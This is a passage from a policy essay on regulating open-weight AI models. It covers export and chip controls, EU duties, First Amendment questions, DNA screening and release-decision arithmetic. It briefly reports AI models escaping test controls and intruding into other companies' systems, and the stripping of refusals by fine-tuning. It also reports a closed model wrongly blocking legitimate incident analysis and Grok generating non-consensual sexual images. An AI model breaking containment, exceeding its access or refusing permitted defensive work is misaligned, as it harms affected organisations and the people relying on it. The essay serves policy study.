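- A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models by ten named Chinese companies, and also "derivative models", which others have made from them by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging.

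Neither was law when Zhou wrote. The rule on derivatives could affect a lot of software, since Cheung and Wang count more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen alone. It would be hard to prove where some of them came from. But a contractor that lies about its product risks losing its government business, which gives the rule more force than an unenforced licence term.

The administration did act on computing power, issuing new limits in November on remote access to American chips, according to Tang (2026) in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Those limits may slow the training of the next Chinese model, but they don't affect copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

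### Should open models face the same tests?

In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the philosopher Mark MacCarthy (2026) argues that the August framework should not have left out open-weight models. He says publishing weights is a business decision and should not excuse a developer from reducing risks. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model. During a security test, an outside tester's mistake let it reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. It would be strange to test that version less carefully, since Meta could never withdraw it once the weights were published.

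Because users can remove an open model's safeguards, it is better to test the model with its refusals already removed, while the developer can still decide not to publish. This answers the common objection that tests of open models are pointless because the safeguards can be removed. MacCarthy responds to the objection differently, arguing that people can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distilling them. That response is rather weak, since the host of a closed model can keep its classifiers running and watch what customers do.

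A mandatory test also needs some consequence for failure. MacCarthy would ban models that fail and enforce the ban through Hugging Face and the American cloud companies. He quotes the journalist Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would bind only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy compares this objection to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. He is probably right that a ban would deter ordinary users and many careless criminals. The comparison is weaker for capable criminals, because anyone with one copy of a model can duplicate it for everyone else, whereas each illegal gun has to be made or acquired separately.

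Restricting published weights would also hurt defenders. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped the controls on a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to use a closed American model to help analyse the attack, but the model's safeguards wrongly flagged the request as hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It said, in an account quoted on Lawfare, that it had finished in hours what would usually take days, without sending sensitive data to anyone else. A hospital under attack could easily face the same problem.

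Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that policymakers preserve a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely, and that they look to the firms that provide access to the models. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American development of open models would push the rest of the world towards Chinese ones. Amodei is less sure that wide access favours defenders. He worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years.

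These are good arguments against banning open models as a class, but weak ones against testing the models before release. The Hugging Face episode shows why banning GLM-5.2 would have been a mistake, and a test might have supported that conclusion. Amodei would require tests of all sufficiently capable models and exempt weaker ones built by start-ups and universities, which would address most complaints about cost.

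Testing foreign models is harder. *Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes requiring them to pass a test before they can enter the American market, much as China already requires approval for public AI services. American and British officials have examined K3's hacking ability, so a developer's refusal to cooperate need not prevent a test. But if the weights are already public, officials can only warn people about a bad result. Amodei and MacCarthy both recognise that preventing the release would take an agreement with Beijing.

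### Are weights speech?

An American law that required permission to publish weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The appeal judges who sided with Daniel Bernstein in 1999 reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. They stressed that they were not calling all software expressive, and their reasoning covered only code that people write for other people to read. The court later withdrew the opinion.

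Nobody writes model weights by hand, and a person who opened the file would see billions of numbers. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights function mainly as instructions to a machine. Lawyers who disagree point to what the weights produce and what they come from. One article on Lawfare contends that language models are models of expressive activity and therefore have a strong claim to be "pure speech", which would make restrictions very hard to defend. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* answers that a model's output is not a message from any person, since it may express opinions that nobody at the company holds. The article still accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional.

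Rozenshtein's argument seems more convincing for a company that ships a product. A scientist who publishes weights so that others can check a finding has a stronger claim, because the weights are then part of what the scientist is telling them.

A restriction on publishing weights could survive even if courts treated weights as speech. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs, was a form of speech, but upheld an order against distributing it because the law was aimed at what the program did. Similar reasoning could support a law against publishing models that can carry out serious cyberattacks. A ban on models simply because they are Chinese would be harder to defend. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law forcing the sale of TikTok, largely because the app collected data on Americans, but K3 sends nothing to China when an American hospital runs it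 on its own machines.

Licensing raises a further problem, because it stops publication in advance. American courts are especially suspicious of such "prior restraints". Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, yet they still classify limits on open release as a prior restraint. Under *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, a licensing scheme for speech needs three protections:

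1. The agency must decide within a short, fixed time.
2. If it wants to refuse, it must go to court and prove its case.
3. The court must rule promptly.

The judges in Bernstein's case found that the encryption rules failed this test because officials had almost unlimited discretion, some applications had no firm deadline, and applicants had no proper route to a court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections even though nobody knows whether weights are speech. This is prudent because a court might otherwise strike down the whole system just when the government needed it. The system would also need published, specific standards, such as a score on a defined test. The secret August framework would probably fail nearly every part of the judges' test if Congress simply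 made it compulsory and extended it to open models.

Speed also matters to the government. A court can keep a model private while it considers the evidence, but if the developer publishes the weights first, the court has little left to decide.

### Europe's duties for open and modified models

The European Union mostly regulates the developer rather than the published weights. Under its AI Act, a developer that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It must still have a policy for obeying EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data.

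The exemption excludes some models that many people would call open. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or makes large users get separate permission. K3's licence would probably fail for the second reason.

The exemption also does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft, whether or not they publish the weights. The EU has therefore largely adopted MacCarthy's position for the biggest models, although developers do most of the testing themselves.

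These duties are most useful before release. If the Commission later asked a developer to withdraw an open model, the developer could close its service and delete its download page, but could not disable copies people had already downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, concluded that current frameworks were not equipped to deal with the risks of open models.

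Someone who modifies a model can take on a developer's duties, but only after a lot of retraining. The guidelines set the line at one third of the computing used to train the original:

C_modification > C_original / 3

A person who can't find out how much compute was used to train the original model applies a threshold of one third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, or one third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. The duties cover only the modification, so a company above the threshold would not have to document the original developer's work.

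A rough calculation shows how high this line is. Training takes about six operations for each weight and each token, so

C ≈ 6 × N × D

for a model with N weights that learns from D tokens. A model with 100 billion weights and 17 trillion tokens of training text needs about 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning all of it on 300 million tokens, the amount in the longest attacks on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, takes about 1.8 × 10^20. That is some 19,000 times too little to reach the line, and removing a model's refusals usually takes far less text.

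The computing threshold protects a clinic that adapts a model to read X-rays and could never do a leading developer's paperwork. Under the same test, a person who strips out the refusals and republishes the model does not become its provider. The threshold can't distinguish these two cases, but a rule based on whether the modification removed a safeguard could. A regulator would still have to identify the people behind anonymous accounts.

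### China has the power and has rarely used it

China has more power than Europe or the United States over the developers of the strongest open models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, writes that Beijing can certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means. Webster infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 as unacceptable risks.

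In a speech in Shanghai the day after K3's release, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, which many listeners took as an endorsement of open weights. But he also asked for AI to remain secure and controllable, and Webster thinks the government has yet to decide how to balance the two goals.

Openness has practical benefits for Beijing. Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones, but publishing weights lets people elsewhere run and improve their models. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their chips to these models. Cheung and Wang add that the government, banks and armed forces can run such a model offline on secret data, without depending on a supplier that could cut them off. The Fable suspension makes that concern credible.

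Webster doubts that dissidents using open models would change Chinese officials' minds about open weights, because the state already watches the platforms where dissidents would need to reach people. A serious cyberattack on China or a demonstration of a biological weapon might, although officials could respond by requiring better safeguards instead of closed weights. He also cites a Silicon Valley consensus that the leading open Chinese models are roughly six months behind the leading American ones. Several Chinese experts have told him that the Americans will probably meet any new danger first, and he suggests that officials may think this gives them time to block Chinese releases.

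This last argument is clever but risky, because it assumes that American companies will notice the danger and make it public, and that Chinese models will develop the same abilities in the same order. The warning comes too late if a Chinese developer has already published a model with the dangerous ability.

CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their best models, with options that went as far as barring public release. Cheung and Wang describe growing support among Chinese legal scholars for a tiered system. One proposal would let developers file a notice for basic models, require a security assessment for advanced ones, and keep the most sensitive closed in principle.

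On 16 October the Chinese government published draft export controls with some of this structure, covering 23 AI technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. A researcher quoted in the article describes the scheme more broadly, saying it would prohibit exports of "core" large models and restrict exports of "important" ones. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws.

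China's draft exempts foreigners who use a Chinese model over a network, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Washington's order on Fable, by contrast, restricted use by people who never received the weights. China's approach fits the idea of an export better and lets Chinese companies keep selling access abroad.

The draft does not cover technology that is already public, and neither do American rules. The important question is whether a developer would need permission to publish a new model. The ministry promised simplified licences for open-source exports, which suggests that some releases would. If officials gave permission routinely, little would change, but they would have a formal way to refuse. The public could comment until 15 November.

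Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 that same month, so the proposal had not stopped releases of leading models. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any particular country. A later CNAS commentary described a potential shift away from open weights. Companies may also close their models for commercial reasons. Alibaba held back the strongest version of Qwen 3.6, then resumed publishing weights with Qwen 3.8 and asked outside hosts for a share of their revenue.

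### Banning the DeepSeek app

Several governments have restricted the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI products while leaving its model weights available. DeepSeek published its R1 model under the MIT licence in January 2025 and offered the same model through a free app. Within weeks, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and Australia and Taiwan barred its products from government use. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app for about two months.

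These bans had identifiable targets. App stores can remove an app in one country, and a government can tell its own staff what to install. But anyone in Rome or Seoul could still download R1's weights from Hugging Face. American cloud companies also offered the model, including Microsoft, which forbade its own employees to use the app, citing the storage of data in China and the risk of propaganda.

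Microsoft's position was more consistent than it sounds, because the app sends conversations to DeepSeek's servers, while a copy of R1 on Microsoft's servers or a hospital's own does not. Since the regulators' main worry was privacy, they had little reason to pursue the weights. A copy hosted elsewhere can still produce propaganda, however, because training can build political bias into the weights. The American company Perplexity removed some of this bias by fine-tuning R1 to answer questions that Chinese censors forbid, and published the modified model.

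*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) advises governments to base policy on a detailed understanding of how people deploy Chinese models. For DeepSeek's R1, that would have meant separate rules for the app and for local copies. Banning the app can protect a hospital's patient records from a foreign company, but it doesn't stop a criminal from using the downloaded weights to attack the hospital.

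## Control through hardware and through the harmful act

A criminal who downloads R1's weights still needs a computer to run them on and a victim to attack. Governments can restrict access to computers by controlling advanced chips, or they can try to prevent and punish the attack, and neither approach depends on the model refusing requests.

### Why chips are easier to restrict than files

Anyone can copy a file of weights for almost nothing, but an advanced AI chip has to be made in one of a few factories, then shipped, installed and powered. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts before any cooling. A data centre of that size is hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

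The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022. In April 2025 it also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but it reversed that decision in July. It later decided to allow sales of the stronger H200. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concludes that the H200 decision eases China's chip shortage in the short term but does not change its push to make its own chips.

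China is short of AI chips. Time describes the shortage as holding back Chinese AI development, while electricity is plentiful. Epoch AI's figures on smuggling imply that China had only about 9% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It is harder to tell how much the controls contributed, since Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also cites limited capital as a cause.

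The controls may have slowed the training of Chinese models but helped to spread the finished ones, by encouraging developers short of chips to publish their weights. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes China as partly constrained by the controls and organised around open development.

### What smuggling shows

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total.

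Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up the chips that had allegedly left legal supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the likely sales per seller, which gave about 700,000. The two estimates roughly agree, which is reassuring, although both rely on press investigations. The largest unknown is the amount of undetected smuggling.

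Trade records are further evidence of this. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under investigation, shows why paperwork is a weak barrier. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) reports that Megaspeed's ownership moved to a new Singaporean entity three weeks after Washington blocked sales to companies with Chinese headquarters. Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023 and later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Nvidia reportedly put it on its own "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told the Senate that he had not believed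 Megaspeed was diverting chips and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries, which was generally legal until November 2026. Under a new American rule, a data centre needs a licence if it uses advanced chips to provide "significant" computing to companies with Chinese headquarters. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that most exports of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too. Honest buyers also face extra work. A supplier with a Malaysian office told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that customers who had already passed background checks now faced a new layer of compliance.

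Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) correctly concludes that people will get around any single point of control, but a leaky control can still matter. The tolerable amount of leakage depends on how many chips the unwanted activity needs.

### How much hardware a model needs

A model's weights take up

M = N × b / 8

bytes of memory, where N is the number of weights and b is the number of bits used to store each one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, they need

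2.8 × 10^12 × 4 / 8 = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes

or 1.4 terabytes. Moonshot's published files are a little larger, at 1.56 terabytes, presumably because some of the weights are stored more precisely. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding those files takes at least 20 chips, and more to leave room for users' requests.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
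| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Three servers with eight H100s each |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 117 billion | About 58 GB | One H100 |
| The smallest Llama 3 | 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |

Few people own three such servers, but a ransomware gang could rent them. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, the 24 chips would cost $72 an hour. A patient user could also keep the weights in ordinary computer memory, which is slower and cheaper. No plausible chip control would stop someone from running an 8-billion-weight model on a laptop.

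Even small smuggling operations could supply enough hardware to run K3. One merchant in Shenzhen allegedly handled 60 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, which together would have at least 2.4 terabytes of memory. Training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and smuggling that many is much harder to conceal. Chip controls therefore do far more to slow the development of new models than to stop people from using published ones.

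### Chips that report their location

American officials have hidden trackers in some shipments of chips, according to Reuters reporting cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The proposed Chip Security Act would go further and require a way to check where exported chips are after delivery. Its sponsors hope to include it in the annual defence bill.

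*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes a comparison of five kinds of check on AI chips by researchers at Georgetown University. Only two, visiting the chips and timing signals to them, were accurate, secure, verifiable and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did.

Timing works as follows:

1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number.
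2. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the time t that the exchange took.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be no farther away than

d = 200 × t / 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 6 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. For this reason, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* considers the method harder to fake than satellite positioning, though less precise. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key. It also can't locate a chip that is never connected to the internet, though the missing answer would give investigators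 a reason to visit.

The technology seems close to ready. IAPS judged a software version feasible and relatively cheap. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026) reports that a congressman who sponsors the bill says Nvidia's staff privately told him "of course we can do this". Nvidia has since announced that it will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips.

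A chip's location does not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The responsible agency must also follow up on alarms, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but not random ones, so a company with advance notice could hide the evidence. This objection does not depend on legal expertise, which Rehman does not claim to have.

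Other proposals would have the chip enforce a rule, for example by refusing to run without a licence that expires every few months. This is technically harder because the owner holds the chip and has a strong incentive to defeat the lock, as Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining showed. It would also worry foreign customers. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected backdoors in the H20, and the company replied that its chips had no kill switches and should never have them. A licence could limit who runs large models, but it could not control what they use them for.

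### Screening orders for DNA

Controls on the harmful act apply no matter which AI model the person used, or whether they used one at all. Someone who wants to build a dangerous virus from a design usually needs synthetic DNA, and most laboratories buy it from specialist companies. Many of these companies compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, an employee checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it. A vaccine researcher can still get the material, but has to give a name and an institution.

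The International Gene Synthesis Consortium says its members, who have agreed to screen orders, represent about 80% of the world's capacity. A buyer who wants to avoid screening could try the remaining fifth of the market, or use a desktop machine that lets laboratories make their own DNA. A 2024 US policy required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

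Screening is an important control point, but it can also fail where companies do it. In 2024, Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported placing disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 of them sent the fragments. A buyer would still need skill to assemble a working virus from them.

AI also makes it harder to screen DNA orders, because it can redesign a toxin so that its sequence no longer resembles the original. In a computer-based test published in *Science* in 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues found that existing screening software missed many redesigned proteins. After its suppliers updated it, the software caught an average of 97% of those judged most likely to work. A DNA company can install the update at once and use it to screen every later customer's order.

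### Repairing software faster

The equivalent for ransomware is to remove the software flaw it exploits. AI has made this much cheaper. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Models have since become far better at this.

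Installing the repairs is slower. Attackers often start with devices at the edge of a company's network. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations had fully repaired only about 54% of the flaws it examined in these devices over the year, and took a median of 32 days. A hospital can't always repair its equipment itself, because the manufacturer controls the software. Since 2023, American law has required makers of new internet-connected medical devices to give regulators a plan for fixing flaws. The law will help when a hospital buys its next scanner, but the hospital may keep its current one for another ten years.

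### Laws against abusive images

British law has covered computer-made images of child abuse since 1994, long before AI could generate them. In 2024 a court in Bolton sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison for crimes that included using AI software to turn photographs of real children into abuse images. In February 2025 police announced 25 arrests in an operation, led by Denmark and supported by Europol, against a group that distributed AI-made abuse images.

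These cases show that the law works against people the police can identify, but the amount of material is growing quickly. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, counted 3,440 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

The UK government therefore acted against the tools as well. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence to create, possess or supply an AI model made or adapted to produce child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Unlike the European Union's computing threshold, this test of purpose covers anyone who fine-tunes a model for abuse, however little computing they use, while exempting the clinic with its X-rays. The offence doesn't cover general image models that can be misused, and the police still have to find whoever has the illegal model.

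The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including images made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a child. Since May 2026, websites that host users' posts have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid complaint. Civil liberties groups warn that websites will delete lawful material to be safe, because the Act gives the person who posted it no right to contest a removal.

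The federal offence covers publishing an image or threatening to publish it, but not making it. In England and Wales, making such an image of an adult without consent has been a crime since February 2026. The government hurried that offence into force after users of X used its hosted model, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. No police force could prosecute on that scale, and a 48-hour deadline for removing images would have come too late for many victims. Restricting Grok was much quicker, so laws against the act are no substitute for safeguards on a model that somebody can still control.

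### Resilience or restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor extend their earlier argument about phishing to AI policy as a whole. They doubt that governments can keep capable models in a few hands for long, because many organisations can train them and the cost keeps falling. They also argue that trying to do so makes society more fragile, because everyone's safety then depends on a few companies containing their models, and a single leak defeats the policy. They add that those companies gain a great deal of power in the meantime.

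Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making harm less likely to succeed and easier to recover from. Faster repairs, email scanners and DNA screening all help against attackers who use an unknown or stolen model. Defenders can use AI too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to have time to adapt, because organisations take years to change how they work even when new abilities arrive quickly.

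The main reply is that some harms are too fast or too large to absorb. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagined a world where physics allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Cities could not have become resilient to that, so the only options would have been to restrict the materials or watch everybody. Some future technologies may be just as hard to defend against.

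An engineered virus is the realistic version of this worry. If infections double every d days, then after t days they have multiplied by

2^(t/d)

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, hopes to have new vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a threat. If infections double every five days, they can grow about a millionfold in that time. Real outbreaks slow down as people avoid one another, but the first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months, even with enormous funding. AI's slow spread through the economy offers little protection, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for hospitals or companies to change how they work.

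Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore strong for phishing and fairly strong for ransomware, where a hospital with good backups can recover. It is much weaker for pandemics. They are right that restricting models won't work forever, but even a year's delay would be valuable if governments used it to stockpile protective equipment and require every DNA supplier to screen its orders. Someone also has to build and pay for resilience, and a government that leaves models unrestricted because it expects society to adapt takes on much of that cost.

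## Deciding on a release that cannot be undone

Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a company can publish a hosted model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them once they are published. This should affect the decision to publish even when a hidden danger is unlikely.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has to choose between publishing a new model's weights and hosting it. All the numbers here are invented. Open release brings benefits of 100 and hosting brings 70, because some hospitals can't send patient records to another company's servers. There is a probability p that the model has a danger which testing missed. That danger would cost 1,000 if nobody could withdraw the model and 50 if the developer could. The expected values are

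open: 100 − 1,000p

hosted: 70 − 50p

Open release is better only if

p < 30 / 950 ≈ 3.2%

A developer that is 95% sure its model is safe should therefore host it, although publishing would probably have turned out better.

The result depends on the gap between the two losses. If the harm came so suddenly that withdrawing the model prevented none of it, both losses would be 1,000, and hosting would have no advantage over publishing. The developer would then have to consider not releasing the model at all.

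Hosting is also less reversible than the example assumes. The programmer who blogs as antirez argues that leaks are the real risk, since a closed model is only a few terabytes of data and a single person with access could copy it. If there were a one-in-ten chance that someone would steal the hosted weights and spread them, the expected cost of a danger under hosting would rise from 50 to

0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 145

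and the threshold would rise from 3.2% to about 3.5%. Leaks are a good reason to improve security, but they have to be very likely before they do much to justify publishing.

### Marginal risk

Criminals who can't get this model may use another one. Suppose that half of either loss would occur anyway through other models. The developer's choice then affects only the other half, 500 or 25, and the threshold doubles to about 6.3%. In general, if a share a of either loss would occur anyway, open release is better when

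p < 30 / (950 × (1 − a))

When a is 90%, the threshold is about 32%. Two developers who agree on how dangerous a model is can still disagree about publishing it because they disagree about what criminals already have.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the added part marginal risk. They define it as the extent to which open models increase the risk from deliberate misuse beyond closed models or existing technologies, such as web search. To assess it for a particular kind of misuse, they propose six steps:

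1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences work.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They stress that these gaps leave the studies insufficient to show an added risk, but don't make them wrong.

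They also tried the method on two threats. They found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without consent, because people can fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person and then share it with others who have no technical skill. They found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. That second judgement dates from early 2024, and open models have become far better at hacking since, so a developer could not rely on it today.

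The method doesn't settle whether to publish because, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, it gives no way to weigh benefits against risks and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. In the worked example, the method helps estimate the losses and the share a, but it doesn't provide the benefit figures of 100 and 70, and it covers only part of p.

A more serious objection is that many small increments can add up to a large one. Suppose each new open model gives attackers 10% more help than the best one before it. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but after ten releases attackers have 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times as much help. Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, give the same warning and conclude that developers should also consider absolute risk. In practice this means setting a level of ability above which a developer won't publish, whatever its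 rivals have done. But if a rival has already released a model above that level, holding back may be a large sacrifice that prevents very little harm.

### OpenAI's test of its own model

OpenAI checked gpt-oss-120b against two limits before publishing it in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company asked whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

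To answer these questions, Wallace and colleagues took the role of an attacker. They assumed this attacker had technical expertise, good training data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They made one version of the model that almost never refused requests. They then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. The biology training included access to a web browser, and the hacking training used 264 practice challenges. OpenAI did not publish any of these versions.

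| Comparison | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| With o3, a hosted OpenAI model rated below "High" | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the others; similar on average in outside tests | No better on any test |
| With other open models | Generally the best, but on most tests at least one other came close | Not compared |

The extra training clearly improved the model's results in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. The training made little difference in hacking, where the original model had never refused the test tasks and failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly. None of the models, including o3, could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss stayed below "High" in both areas, and the company published the weights.

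Testing a modified model improved on checking whether the original refuses harmful requests. The rival models had no extra training or browsing tools, which would tend to make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. That makes the finding of a small marginal risk more convincing. The comparison with o3 is less cautious because, for biology, OpenAI used a version without refusals to represent what someone might extract with jailbreaks. If o3's safeguards stop most people in practice, open release gives those people more help than the comparison suggests.

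Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data was limited, their tools were simple and their tests mostly used harmless stand-ins for parts of an attack. They also didn't try to put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The results of any such test can also become outdated, because the weights stay the same while the methods for getting more out of them improve. The maker of an open model can repeat the test each year but can only report the result, whereas a host can act on it.

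The baseline also changed during the test. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1. Partway through, two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out, and OpenAI cited their abilities in biology as evidence that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. The comparison was legitimate, since criminals could download those models too. But OpenAI's case for publishing became stronger because other companies had published first, and the next developer can now include gpt-oss in its own baseline.

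Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, criticise the test for relying on a moving target and on OpenAI's internal framework, with no external oversight. OpenAI did show its method to three outside reviewers, and it acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they marked as most urgent. But the reviewers could only advise, and OpenAI decided whether its own model was safe enough to publish.

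### Whether other developers do the same

Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other such test. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, and Özcan and colleagues note that neither presented a comparable evaluation. Some companies may have run one privately, but outsiders can't check unpublished results.

There are signs of change in China. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the developer Z.AI, described worst-case fine-tuning tests as a necessary step. They also argue that developers should set stricter limits for open models than for hosted ones, because an ability is more likely to cause harm without the safeguards a host can apply. The worked example uses the same reasoning. Their argument will matter more if Z.AI publishes results from such tests on its own models.

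Careful testing by one company also has limited value if others don't test. As Özcan and colleagues observed in their longer report, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Suppose ten developers each have an equally dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is

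1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

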